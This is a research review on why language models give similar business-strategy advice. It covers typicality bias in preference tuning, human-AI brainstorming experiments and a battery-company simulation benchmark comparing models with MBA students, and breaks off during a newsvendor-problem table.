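Researchers can occasionally trace a model's preference to its source. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno linked an open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its tuning data. Nobody has traced the preference for differentiation in this way. Jiang and colleagues thought model-written data might explain some of the similarity between companies' models, but said secrecy about training made the cause hard to establish.

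### Raters who prefer familiar answers

Preference tuning can narrow answers further if the people who rate them prefer familiar-sounding text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference *typicality bias*. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to like things they have seen before and to trust text that is easy to read.

They tested the idea on 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request that raters had judged equally correct. They measured how typical an answer was by the probability that an untuned model assigned to its wording. Raters tended to judge the more typical answer more helpful, and the odds that they did so rose by 42% to 47% with each standard deviation increase in the difference in typicality.

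Some of the apparent preference for familiar answers that Zhang and colleagues measured could be a reasonable preference for clarity. One of two equally correct answers can be much clearer than the other, and clear writing may also be easier for a model to predict.

Replacing human raters with models would not necessarily remove the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models that seemed to prefer their own writing preferred any text they found easy to predict. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each answer and found that automated scores matched the human ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good. Training on such scores may teach a model to favour one of several equally good answers.

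### How preference tuning sharpens a lean

Zhang and colleagues also worked out what typicality bias should do to a model's probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that the untuned model gives to an answer, and *r* the answer's real quality. Suppose raters add a bonus for familiarity, so that

score = *r* + α log *p*

where α is the strength of the bias. Preference tuning looks for answers with high scores, but it also applies a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the untuned model. The best trade-off between the two has a known solution:

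tuned probability ∝ *p* × e^(score/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to": the results still have to be scaled so that they add up to 100%. Substituting the score gives

tuned probability ∝ *p*^(1 + α/β) × e^(*r*/β)

If the possible answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out, leaving the original probability raised to the power 1 + α/β. This exponent is greater than 1 whenever raters have any bias towards familiar answers.

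Suppose an untuned model recommends differentiation to a grocer 70% of the time and low prices 30% of the time, and that both recommendations are equally good. If α is twice β, the power is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.343 and 0.027, and dividing each by their sum, 0.370, gives about 93% and 7%.

| Share recommending differentiation before tuning | Share after raising to the power 3 |
|---|---|
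| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 77% |
| 70% | 93% |
| 80% | 98.5% |
| 90% | 99.9% |

Sharpening could make separately built models agree more often even if their developers shared nothing during tuning. If two models each lean 70/30 towards the same answer and respond independently, they match 58% of the time before sharpening and 86% after. If one leans 60/40 towards exploration and the other 60/40 towards exploitation, sharpening reduces matches from 48% to 35%. Sharpening could therefore produce both the agreement on differentiation and the split on exploration in the trendslop experiment.

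Sharpening could also make a strong preference hard to shift. If new facts about a company reduced the untuned model's preference for differentiation from 90% to 80%, the tuned model's preference would fall only from 99.9% to 98.5%. A user would barely notice, although the untuned model's probability of recommending low prices had doubled. This resembles the result for differentiation and augmentation, where rewording the question moved ChatGPT's answers by less than 2%. But if the facts were enough to change which answer the untuned model favoured, reducing its preference from 60% to 40%, the tuned model would respond more strongly, with its preference falling from 77% to 23%.

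Higher quality can still overcome the lean, but typicality bias increases the difference in quality needed. In the 70/30 example, suppose low prices are actually better for this grocer. Without typicality bias, the model would favour low prices only if their quality factor, e^(*r*/β), were more than 2.3 times the one for differentiation. With a power of 3, it would have to be more than 12.7 times as large.

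The power of 3 is only an illustration. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at about 0.6, but this estimate cannot be put directly into the formula because they used an average over the fragments of each answer, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The value of β varies with the training method. The formula also assumes that tuning reaches the best possible trade-off, which real training may not do.

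### McBride's "mean articulation machines"

In *Mean Articulation Machines* (2026), McBride attributes the similarity more to the original training text. He argues that models are good at expressing the "center of gravity" of what people have written on a subject, because they learn frequent patterns best and rarely produce unusual ones. If 90% of the training text said that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* and 10% said that Marlowe did, a model would almost always answer "Shakespeare".

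This usually helps when someone wants a summary of a well-known subject. McBride thinks it is a serious limitation in strategy, where a valuable idea may be one that few people have written about.

McBride acknowledges that "mean" is a loose metaphor. A model that reproduced the proportions in the text would name Marlowe one time in ten, so those proportions alone can't explain why a model would almost never name him. McBride points to the rules for picking words, which often discard unlikely options. Sharpening during tuning would have a similar effect. The result is closer to the most common answer than to an average. A literal average of differentiation and low cost would look more like the hybrid plans that models gave when Romasanta and colleagues let them answer freely.

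A model that averages over its training text also need not give every company the most common advice in that text. Suppose a model learns from 900 articles that praise distinctive brands and 100 about discount grocers that praise low costs. The most common advice overall is to differentiate, but if someone asks about a discount grocer, the relevant articles are the 100 that praise low costs. McBride allows for this by describing the center of gravity as relative to the prompt. His argument therefore predicts identical advice for different companies only if the model fails to connect a company's details with the relevant part of its training text, or if writers gave every kind of company the same advice.

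Word frequency does not predict models' favourite answers well. Parikh checked which of all the answers models gave to a prompt was the most common word in general writing, and it matched the models' most frequent answer for only 14 of 96 prompts. Models asked to name a vegetable said "potato" in only 4 of 828 answers, although it is a more common word than "carrot". If models had chosen answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answers would have received an average share of 12%, but they received 63%. Fortier and colleagues likewise found that frequency in the training text could not by itself predict which metaphors a model would favour.

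These findings rule out a crude version of McBride's argument, but not one that takes the prompt into account, because "carrot" may be the more common example when people write about vegetables in general. To test that version on strategy, researchers would have to count how often writers recommend each strategy to companies in particular situations, then check whether a model's advice follows those counts.

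### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

If tuning hides variety that the original model had, a different prompt might recover some of it. Zhang and colleagues suggest *verbalized sampling*, which means asking for several answers at once, each with its probability. A grocer might ask for five strategies and an estimate of how likely the model would be to give each one. The most typical response to a request for one joke is a familiar joke, but a typical list of five jokes with probabilities has to contain some variety.

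*Verbalized Sampling* compares the method with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list. The scores below are averages across models, and a higher score means the answers were less alike.

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Most of the improvement came from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities as well helped a little more. People who compared pairs of answers also rated answers from lists with probabilities the most varied. For jokes, their average rating on a four-point scale was 1.83 for single answers, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities.

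The basic method lowered quality somewhat, but less in larger models. Asking larger models to reason step by step first, or to produce the answers over several turns, raised both quality and variety. Another language model judged the quality, so these results may reflect that model's biases. Zhang and colleagues found no loss of factual accuracy or safety.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reported less favourable results, finding that adding probabilities worked about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for many answers. On simple questions, 50 answers from GPT-4o covered 90% of the possibilities with a plain request and 84% with probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 89% and 90%. A manager could reasonably start by asking for a plain list.

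Asking models to be creative may add less variety than it seems to. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write metaphors as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid whatever most models would say. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Some of the extra variety may have been in the wording rather than the ideas.

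None of these experiments tested business strategy, where variety is useful mainly for finding options. A model that picked strategies at random would give very varied advice while ignoring the company. The probabilities describe how likely each answer is, not how likely the strategy is to succeed, and a model might give differentiation 60% for every grocer in the country. The owners would still need to change the grocer's costs in the prompt and ask again to find out whether the model had considered them.

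## Business ideas written with and without AI

A language model working alone tends to repeat a few answers, but people who use one can ask different questions, add what they know and discard what they don't like. This could restore much of the missing variety. Several research teams have tested this by giving a model to some people and not to others, then comparing the quality and range of their ideas. The trendslop experiment did not compare people in this way. Most of the results come from GPT-4 or older models, now several generations out of date.

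### Consultants inventing a shoe

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The researchers asked 385 of them to develop a shoe for a neglected market or sport. The work had 18 parts, including listing at least ten ideas, choosing one, and writing slogans and a press release. The other 373 advised a fictional clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in. In each group, about a third of the consultants worked without AI, a third used GPT-4, and a third used GPT-4 after a short course on prompting. Good results counted towards their bonuses.

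| Result | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: average quality out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe: share of the 18 parts completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Clothing: share choosing the right brand | 84% | 71% | 60% |

Business students who did not know which consultants had used GPT-4 graded the shoe work 30% to 34% higher when consultants had used it. Product-design students who rated each shoe idea separately for creativity found a smaller gain of 12% to 14%. When three of those design students graded all 18 parts of the work, the gain was 36% to 39%. GPT-4 therefore seems to have helped more with developing and presenting ideas than with coming up with them.

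Consultants who used GPT-4 also produced ideas that were 41% less diverse, according to BCG's own account of the experiment, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023). The 2026 article does not analyze how similar the ideas were, so this finding has less support than the gains in quality.

In 2023 the researchers also asked ChatGPT the shoe question in 100 separate sessions with no consultant involved. Those ideas were the most alike. Consultants using GPT-4 restored some variety, but consultants working without it produced the most varied ideas.

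One reason for the sameness is that many consultants barely changed what GPT-4 wrote. Most commonly, they kept nearly 90% of its text. Candelon and colleagues found that consultants who departed further from GPT-4's draft tended to get lower grades. This is only a correlation, and some who copied may have worked hard on their prompts first. But if copying does lead to better grades, each consultant benefits from submitting the model's idea, even though the firm then receives the same idea many times.

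### How researchers measure similarity

To measure the variety of a set of ideas, researchers usually compare the texts in pairs. The simplest method counts shared words. Take three plans for a grocer:

- Plan A: Cut prices in every store and close the butcher counter.
- Plan B: Raise prices in every store and keep the butcher counter.
- Plan C: Become the cheapest grocer in town and stop selling fresh meat.

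Give every word its own position in a list, and for each plan write 1 if it contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. The similarity of two lists, *a* and *b*, is

similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Plans A and B have ten words each and share eight, so their similarity is 8 ÷ (√10 × √10) = 0.80. Plan C has 11 words and shares only "in", "and" and "the" with plan A, so their similarity is 3 ÷ (√10 × √11) = 0.29. By this measure, two opposite plans are nearly the same, and two versions of one plan have little in common.

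Embedding models reduce this problem by replacing the ones and zeros with learned numbers, so "cut prices" and "cheapest" should get similar lists. The formula stays the same. For the shoe ideas, the researchers used Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns each text into 512 numbers. They compared each consultant's ideas with those of everyone else in the same group and averaged the results.

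An embedding model would probably give plans A and C a high similarity score. It might also give A and B a high score, because both are about prices and butchers. A high average score can therefore hide real differences between plans. This is a serious weakness when comparing strategies, because raising prices and cutting them lead to different kinds of company.

Percentages based on these scores are also easy to misread. A 41% loss of diversity does not mean that 41% of the ideas were duplicates. If diversity is one minus the average similarity, it falls by 41% when similarity rises from 0.30 to 0.59, and also when similarity rises from 0.61 to 0.77.

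### Brainstorming with ChatGPT

Counting distinct ideas avoids some of these problems. In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalysed five experiments in which Lee and Chung had randomly assigned people to do creative tasks with or without ChatGPT. The tasks included coming up with gift ideas, toys and new uses for household items, and each person submitted one idea. Lee and Chung had found that ChatGPT made individual ideas more original and useful.

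One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* reports that only 6% of the ideas from ChatGPT users were unique, compared with 100% in the human-only group. The sameness went beyond writing style, since nine ChatGPT users independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle", according to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*.

The toy task was an extreme case of a broader pattern. ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less diverse in 37 of the researchers' 45 statistical comparisons, though these comparisons are not independent because they all came from the same five experiments. One experiment showed no clear drop in diversity. The researchers suggest that its task left little room for variety even without ChatGPT.

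According to Axios' *Study* (2025), GPT-4's ideas were more diverse than GPT-3.5's but still far less diverse than people's. Newer models still repeat themselves on open questions, so this improvement doesn't show that the problem will disappear.

Some of the sameness came from the users, who often typed similar prompts. Meincke and Terwiesch recommend varying the prompt, breaking the task into steps, and having people write down their own ideas before they consult a model. Meincke also suggests trying five models, though this may help less than expected because models from different developers often give the same answer. Five colleagues who each spend ten minutes writing down ideas without AI could well add more variety.

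The same trade-off appears in fiction. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes an experiment in which AI help made individual stories more novel, especially those by less creative writers, but made the stories as a group more alike.

However, seeing a model's ideas does not always make a group's ideas more alike. In an experiment with more than 800 people in over 40 countries, participants read ideas from ChatGPT or from earlier participants, then wrote their own. Those who saw many ChatGPT ideas wrote ideas that were no more creative but were more varied as a set. In a word-guessing game, groups that mixed people with Gemini 2.5 agents did better than groups of only people or only agents, and kept making varied guesses.

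These results may differ from those of the BCG experiment because the readers of ChatGPT's ideas still had to think of their own, whereas a consultant could submit GPT-4's text almost unchanged. If that is the reason, a grocer could preserve variety by letting managers read a model's suggestions but asking them to write the plan themselves. Nobody directly compared the two ways of working in these experiments.

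### A contest between a crowd and GPT-4

In *The Crowdless Future?*, Boussioux, Lane and colleagues (2024) studied business ideas for a circular economy, in which companies reuse materials instead of throwing them away. They ran an open contest that attracted 125 people from various industries, and prompted GPT-4 to produce competing entries. 300 outside evaluators each judged 13 of 234 solutions.

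The human crowd's entries were more novel than GPT-4's, both on average and among the most novel entries from each. GPT-4's entries did better on strategic viability, financial value, environmental value and overall quality.

The result also depended on how the researchers prompted GPT-4. Telling the model to make each solution different from its earlier ones worked better than requesting each solution independently. businessdatasolutions' *Boussioux, Lane, Zhang, Jacimovic & Lakhani — The Crowdless Future?* (2026), a summary of the study, gives average novelty scores of 3.51 for the crowd, 3.23 for independent requests and 3.47 for requests to be different. If those figures are right, that one instruction removed most of the gap in average novelty between GPT-4 and the crowd.

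A company can give that instruction only if it makes all the requests in one place. If a hundred managers each use a separate conversation, none of them can tell the model to avoid the answers the others received. Rival companies have the same problem, and they wouldn't share their conversations even if they could.

GPT-4 produced ideas faster and at a much lower cost than the crowd. Entrepreneur reports that the crowd's 125 submissions took 2,520 hours and cost $2,555, while 730 solutions from GPT-4 took 5.5 hours and cost $27.01. That is about $20 per human idea and less than 4 cents per GPT-4 idea. How useful the cheaper ideas are depends on how many are really different from one another.

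The contest can't show what happens when people use AI in their own work, because the researchers, rather than the crowd, wrote all the prompts for GPT-4. The solutions may also vary in more than one way. According to an earlier abstract of the study, reproduced in The Living Library's *The Crowdless Future?*, both sets covered a similar range of industries, but the human texts varied more in meaning.

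### Better ideas and a worse best idea

A company that will use only one idea cares about the best of the set, not the average. *GenAI and Creative Problem Solving* (Boussioux, 2024), a set of slides on the contest research, lists variance as a benefit of asking a crowd, because the company is more likely to find an exceptional idea among the bad ones when quality varies more.

Suppose a grocer asks 100 employees for a new store concept. Without AI, their ideas average 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds score between 40 and 60. If the scores follow a bell curve and the ideas are independent, the best one should score about

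average + *c* × standard deviation

where *c* depends only on the number of ideas. It is about 1.16 for five ideas, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. The grocer can expect a best idea of about 50 + 25 = 75 points.

Now every employee uses the same model, which raises the average to 60. If the 100 ideas are near-copies of five, the grocer has only five distinct ideas to choose from.

| Distinct ideas among the 100 | Average score | Expected best score |
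|---|---|---|
| 100, without AI | 50 | 75 |
| 100, with AI | 60 | 85 |
| 20, with AI | 60 | 79 |
| 10, with AI | 60 | 75 |
| 5, with AI | 60 | 72 |
| 1, with AI | 60 | 60 |

With five distinct ideas, the employees' ideas are better on average than before, but the grocer's best option is worse. With about ten distinct ideas, the best option is as good as before.

When the gain in quality is smaller, a smaller loss of variety can cancel it. In the BCG experiment, the design students' creativity ratings rose by about half a point, and the published statistics imply that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about two points. The gain was therefore about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with a full standard deviation in the grocer example. The loss of variety would cancel a gain of that size if 100 ideas contained about 50 distinct ones. This probably understates the benefit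 of GPT-4, because some of the spread in ratings came from graders disagreeing about the same idea. The ideas themselves would vary less than the ratings, so the gain would be larger by comparison.

Variety can also fall without copying. If the model improves weak ideas more than strong ones, their scores move closer together. With an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 6, the best of 100 fully distinct ideas would score about 75, no better than without AI.

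The BCG evidence is mixed. Candelon and colleagues reported that consultants' grades varied much less when they had GPT-4, but GPT-4 had assigned those grades. In the human grades that Dell'Acqua and colleagues published, scores varied slightly more among consultants with GPT-4 than among those without it, with standard deviations of 0.52 to 0.61 against 0.45. Both results use each consultant's average grade over many tasks, so they are little help in judging whether the best shoe idea got better or worse.

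The arithmetic also holds only if the company can recognise its best idea. If the managers choose badly, they will often end up with an idea close to the average, so a higher average is worth more than a wide range. A higher average is also worth more when the company uses everything it produces. A grocer with 100 stores, for example, needs a competent notice about opening hours in every store, and one brilliant notice would not make up for 99 confusing ones.

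Rival companies that launch the same idea also have to split the customers, as grocers in the same town would. Scoring each idea on its own doesn't account for that loss.

### A strategy question with a right answer

Variety has no value when a question has one right answer. The BCG consultants who advised the clothing company faced such a question. They had a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed sufficient, but details in the interviews pointed to a different brand than the spreadsheet did. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the material.

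Consultants without AI chose the right brand 84% of the time, compared with 71% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those who also received training. The training warned about this kind of error. Candelon and colleagues wondered whether the training had made people overconfident.

The consultants who used GPT-4 also scored 18% to 25% higher for the coherence and persuasiveness of their recommendations, as judged by graders who did not know the right answer. The improvement appeared even among consultants who chose the wrong brand, which would have made their mistake harder for a client to spot.

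This is closer to the problem of sameness in strategy advice than the shoe task is. A client who hired three consultants who worked without AI would usually get the right answer from at least two, and a mistake by one would stand out. If all three had asked GPT-4, they could easily repeat its mistake, and the client might take their agreement as confirmation. The published results give the share of wrong answers but not whether those answers were the same, so they don't show how often this would happen.

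This failure occurred in 2023, and a current model might solve the case easily. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that a new model can do well on a task that earlier models did badly. But consultants who rely on a newer model in the same way will share whatever mistakes it still makes.

### Whether a common tool can give a company an edge

If every company can buy the same model, it may not help any of them beat the others, because a widely available tool becomes a cost of doing business. The strategy scholar Jay Barney and several co-authors make this argument, which Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan summarises in his contribution to *Can AI Do Strategy?*.

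Csaszar replies that the internet was also becoming widely available in 1995, yet Amazon and Google used it to build lasting advantages. They understood better than others what it made possible, and they gained from economies of scale, their own data, and network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it. He expects AI to reward companies that move early and rebuild their decision processes around it.

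The comparison is of limited help because it starts with two companies that succeeded. Many other companies moved early onto the internet and failed. To test whether foresight made the difference, a researcher would have to identify the companies with foresight before knowing which ones succeeded.

The two sides also agree more than they seem to. Barney is writing about the tool itself, and Csaszar about what a company adds to it. If a grocer with 20 years of loyalty-card records gets better advice from a model than its rivals do, the records are the scarce resource. Barney could accept this example without changing his view. The two sides disagree about whether AI makes such resources more valuable or helps rivals do without them.

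The BCG experiment offers some support for the second possibility. In the 2023 analysis, consultants who had done worse on an earlier task without AI improved by 43% on the shoe work, compared with 17% for those who had done better. Candelon and colleagues conclude that more proficient people have little edge once everyone has GPT-4. They expect differences between companies that use it for the same tasks to shrink in a similar way, and suggest that companies adapt models with their own data to stand out. Skill at prompting might also help a company stand out, but the short course raised average quality only from 5.68 to 5.86, and any rival could teach the same course.

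Csaszar also cites his own earlier study, in which experienced investors rated business plans written by a language model above plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up accelerator. This is good evidence that models can write attractive plans, but not that a company would gain an advantage from one, since its competitors could ask a model for a plan too.

BCG's *Look for New Ways to Create Value When Deploying GenAI* (2026) provides more relevant evidence, from real companies. It cites research on 800 American public companies and argues that competition is already taking away the productivity gains from AI. This follows from Barney's argument, since if every grocer saves the same amount on paperwork, price competition passes the savings to shoppers. But productivity gains are the easiest to copy, and the finding doesn't show whether some companies are using AI to choose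 better strategies. BCG's researchers recommend reworking company data and creating new products, but their recommendation isn't evidence that companies that did so kept an advantage.

A better test would follow competing companies that adopted similar models at different times. If Barney is right, early adopters' extra profits will disappear as rivals catch up. If Csaszar is right, some adopters will stay ahead for years, and they will be the ones with unusual data or redesigned processes. Researchers would also need to follow companies that had equally good data but did not use it with a model, because a grocer that knows its customers well might have prospered anyway. They would have to record what the companies did as well as what they earned, because profits could stay level if every grocer opened the same store or if each found a different improvement and none gained an advantage.

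## A simulated battery company run by models and by MBA students

In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested whether language models could carry out a company's strategy, which means spending money on some things and not on others, often for years before the results appear. They had 34 models run a simulated battery business and compared the results with those of 249 MBA students. Several models beat the average student, but some of the most advanced did worse because they protected the existing business and invested too little in a new one.

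### The Back Bay Battery simulation

Business schools use Back Bay Battery, a simulation by Clayton Christensen and Willy Shih, to teach how established companies deal with new technology. The player manages a battery maker for eight years. At the start, an established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue and a newer device, the supercapacitor, about 20%.

Each year the player sets a price and a sales forecast for each product, and divides a research budget among improvements such as faster charging and cheaper production. The budget can't exceed 3% of forecast revenue, so it never covers every improvement. A high forecast allows a larger budget but is risky, because the game ends early if sales fall 50% short of the forecast in any year. It also ends if sales stay more than 20% short for over three years, or if the business loses money three years in a row.

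Around the fourth year, foreign competition pushes down sales of the established battery. A player can soften the fall by cutting production costs but can't prevent it. Supercapacitor sales can grow very quickly once the technology is good enough, but that takes several years of concentrated research. A single year's experiment almost never succeeds. Players who invest too heavily too soon run out of profits to fund the research. The best results usually come from modest early investment in the supercapacitor while the established battery stays profitable.

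The player therefore has to balance exploration of the new technology with exploitation of the old one.

### Disguising the company

Teaching notes for the simulation are public, and a model might have been trained on them, so Allen and McDonald rewrote the briefing and changed the names. Back Bay Battery became "EnergyCo" and the supercapacitor became the "Quantum Storage Cell". To check that the disguise worked, they asked six models how to win each game. Four described Back Bay Battery accurately, but none gave useful advice about EnergyCo. Four described a nonexistent simulation of that name, and the other two replied that they didn't know of it.

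A model could still recognise the general situation, since business writers have often written about old companies that ignored a new technology. The researchers deliberately left that knowledge available to see whether models would apply it.

Every simulated year, software sent the model the latest sales, customer preferences and market news, and the model replied with 14 numbers and an explanation. The standard prompt was a request for the year's strategic decisions and did not specify whether to aim for profit or growth.

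### What counted as a good result

The composite score combines total profit, total revenue and the supercapacitor's revenue in the final year. To avoid counting the same money twice, the second figure leaves out the third. Each result is put on a scale from 0 for the worst run to 1 for the best:

scaled result = (result − worst) ÷ (best − worst)

The overall score is the average of the scores for profit, revenue and the supercapacitor. Suppose a cautious player gets 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05 on these, and a more adventurous one gets 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The adventurous player wins by 0.57 to 0.42. If profit counted for 60% of the overall score and the other two for 20% each, the cautious player would win by 0.61 to 0.58.

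Counting the supercapacitor separately makes sense because the game stops after eight years but a real company would carry on, and one with an obsolete product would be worth less than its past profits suggest. Still, a model with a low score may have competently pursued a different goal, and Allen and McDonald advise reading the score alongside the three results behind it.

### Which models beat the students

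GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo scored well below the average student. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest of the 21 proprietary models, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four beat the student average, but GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell below it. The 13 open models generally scored lower than the proprietary ones.

GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made relatively high profits but earned very little from the supercapacitor. GPT-5 justified pausing research on the new technology by citing its "long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements". It was using facts about the case, not simply repeating a slogan, but its conclusion is doubtful because a long lead time is a reason to start early and the research was meant to improve the fit.

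Release dates explain only part of the decline that Allen and McDonald describe in the newest models. The versions of o3 and o4-mini they tested are both dated 16 April 2025, but o4-mini came second and o3 did worse than the students. Claude Sonnet 4 came out a month later and did well. A model's size or how its developer trained it may matter more than its release date.

The researchers also ran an easier version in which the game could not end early. GPT-5 and o3 again made high profits and neglected the supercapacitor, so early endings alone did not cause their low scores. But GPT-5.2, a newer model, came first in this version, and o3-mini did noticeably worse than in the harder one. In the harder version, o3-mini had succeeded largely because its cautious pricing made an early end less likely, and in many runs it had invested very little in the supercapacitor. Its first place there is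 therefore weak evidence that older models were better at balancing old and new business.

The benchmark's website, *BBB Benchmark*, describes a "recent regression by the latest state-of-the-art models". The newest models in the published article are GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, which the researchers tested in December 2025. Models released in 2026 may not share the weakness.

The students also had an advantage because they were taking a course on innovation that covered exploration, exploitation and disruption, so they could guess that the exercise was meant to teach them about new technology. The models received only a business briefing, which makes GPT-5's low score less damning and other models' successes more impressive. Some of the 80 students who played in 2023 or later may have used AI despite instructions not to, but the comparison is nearly the same when only the earlier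 classes are included.

In another simulation, people kept a large lead over the models. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) gave models and two senior finance professionals the same company to manage. The professionals scored $152.2 million and kept the company alive in every run. The best model was again a fairly small one, Qwen3.5-9B, which scored $78.8 million and kept the company alive in 80% of runs. Two people are too few to represent finance professionals in general.

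### Telling the models to favour the new technology

GPT-5 may have neglected the supercapacitor because it treated profit as the goal. Allen and McDonald tested this by telling the models to maximise revenue from the new technology while keeping the existing markets profitable.

Average scores fell with the modified prompt. Models such as o3-mini, which had done well with the standard prompt, did much worse. They spent so heavily on the new technology that the core business lost money and the game ended early. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly and still did worse than the lighter models had done with the standard prompt, so a misunderstood goal can explain only part of their caution.

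The lighter models changed their spending more than the most advanced ones when the instruction changed. The researchers suggest that the most advanced models may follow instructions more literally, but "rigid" seems to describe GPT-5 better than "literal". A prompt that corrects one model's bias may not help with another. With o3-mini, the same correction turned a good plan into a bad one.

### Choosing exploration and paying for it

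ChatGPT tended to favour exploration in the trendslop experiment, but GPT-5 mostly chose exploitation when it had a research budget to divide. Economists distinguish between *stated preferences*, which people report, and *revealed preferences*, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles they state when asked general questions with the decisions they make in detailed situations.

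The two results may not conflict, because Romasanta and colleagues counted ChatGPT and GPT-5 as separate systems. If GPT-5 was one of the models that leaned towards exploitation, its answers were consistent with its spending.

If the same model does recommend exploration and then fail to fund it, the wording could be responsible. "Exploration" is an attractive word, and a model can choose it without giving anything up, whereas in the simulation every dollar for the supercapacitor leaves a dollar less for the established battery. The yearly results may also discourage investment, because research reduces profit immediately and may bring in nothing for years.

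A model may also state a good rule correctly but not follow it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) examined this "knowing-doing gap" in Gemma 2, a Google model, using a task in which the player repeatedly chooses among options and has to discover their rewards. A standard rule for such tasks adds a bonus to the value of options that the player has rarely tried. The researchers first had the model calculate these values, then checked whether it chose the option with the highest value or the best of those it had already tried.

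*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that models explored more purposefully and got better results when they reasoned before answering. When the rewards changed over time, however, even reasoning models explored more randomly than people did and made almost no deliberate attempts to learn about uncertain options. The battery market also changes over time, but the comparison is loose because a single year of supercapacitor research reveals very little, whereas one try in these tasks immediately reveals something about an option.

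Models may be more useful for finding new options than for deciding how much to spend on them. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) found that models could suggest good candidates when there were many possible options, but were worse than a simple statistical method at using past results to choose the best one. *Strategy Science March 2026 Special Issue* (2026), by the journal's editor, Todd Zenger, summarises a similar finding by Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam that models were better than people at finding possible analogies for a strategic problem, but not at matching them to the problem.

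Researchers could test the explanations on a single model and a single company. They would ask the model to choose between "exploration" and "exploitation", then between the new battery and the old one, and then to divide $10 million between the two batteries, asking each question with and without a stated goal. A difference between the first two answers would suggest that the wording mattered, and a difference between the second and third would suggest that the cost did. If stating the goal removed the difference, the model had probably assumed another goal when none was given.

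### How much the players differed

The advanced models that neglected the supercapacitor came from more than one developer, so consulting two of them might not have exposed the mistake. It is harder to tell whether the models were more alike than the students.

The students' results varied enormously. Allen and McDonald report an average profit of $62.1 million with a standard error of $5.1 million. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of the number of students gives the standard deviation:

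5.1 × √249 ≈ 80

Students' profits over the whole game averaged $62 million, with a standard deviation of $80 million. If profits followed a bell curve, more than a fifth of the students lost money. The standard deviation within each year's class was between about $73 million and $86 million, so the variation does not come from mixing different years.

The article plots the result of every model run but does not give the spread in numbers. The simulation always gives the same result for the same decisions, so any variation between runs comes from the model. The spread across repeated runs of GPT-5 would show how much results vary when every company consults the same model, and the spread across runs of all the models would show how much they vary when companies choose different ones.

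Final results are a poor measure of how similar the decisions were, though. Two players might put 30% and 35% of their research money into the supercapacitor and finish far apart because only one made the breakthrough in time. Two others could follow opposite plans and both be eliminated in the third year. A better measure would be the share of research money each player gave to the supercapacitor each year. The researchers have published their code, so others could collect these figures for the models.

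Even identical decisions would not prove homogenisation, because every player managed the same company and good players should reach similar plans. To test whether GPT-5 favours the core business by default, researchers would need a second version of the simulation in which the supercapacitor never becomes good enough and the early reports contain some evidence of this. A player who used the evidence would keep investing in the supercapacitor in the original version and stop in the second. In the second version, GPT-5's caution would look wise, and the students' course might have misled them.

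Christensen was best known for his theory that successful companies neglect disruptive technologies, so it is not surprising that the new technology can succeed in his simulation. Many real technologies fail no matter how much a company spends on them.

### Ordering stock when the costs change

A simpler business problem does show what happens when an important fact changes. In the *newsvendor problem*, a seller has to order stock before knowing how many customers will come. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave this problem to GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B, a small open model. Each item sold for 12 francs, leftovers were worthless, and demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. The seller paid 3 francs per item in one condition and 9 in the other.

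The seller should choose an order large enough to meet demand with a probability of

(price − cost) ÷ price

At a cost of 3 francs this is 75%, so the best order is 225. At 9 francs it is 25%, so the best order is 75. The models played 15 rounds and received the demand and profit figures after each. Liu and colleagues compared the models' average orders with those of people in an experiment from 2000.

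| Buyer | Order at a cost of 3 francs | Order at a cost of 9 francs |
|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 |
| People | 177 | 134 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
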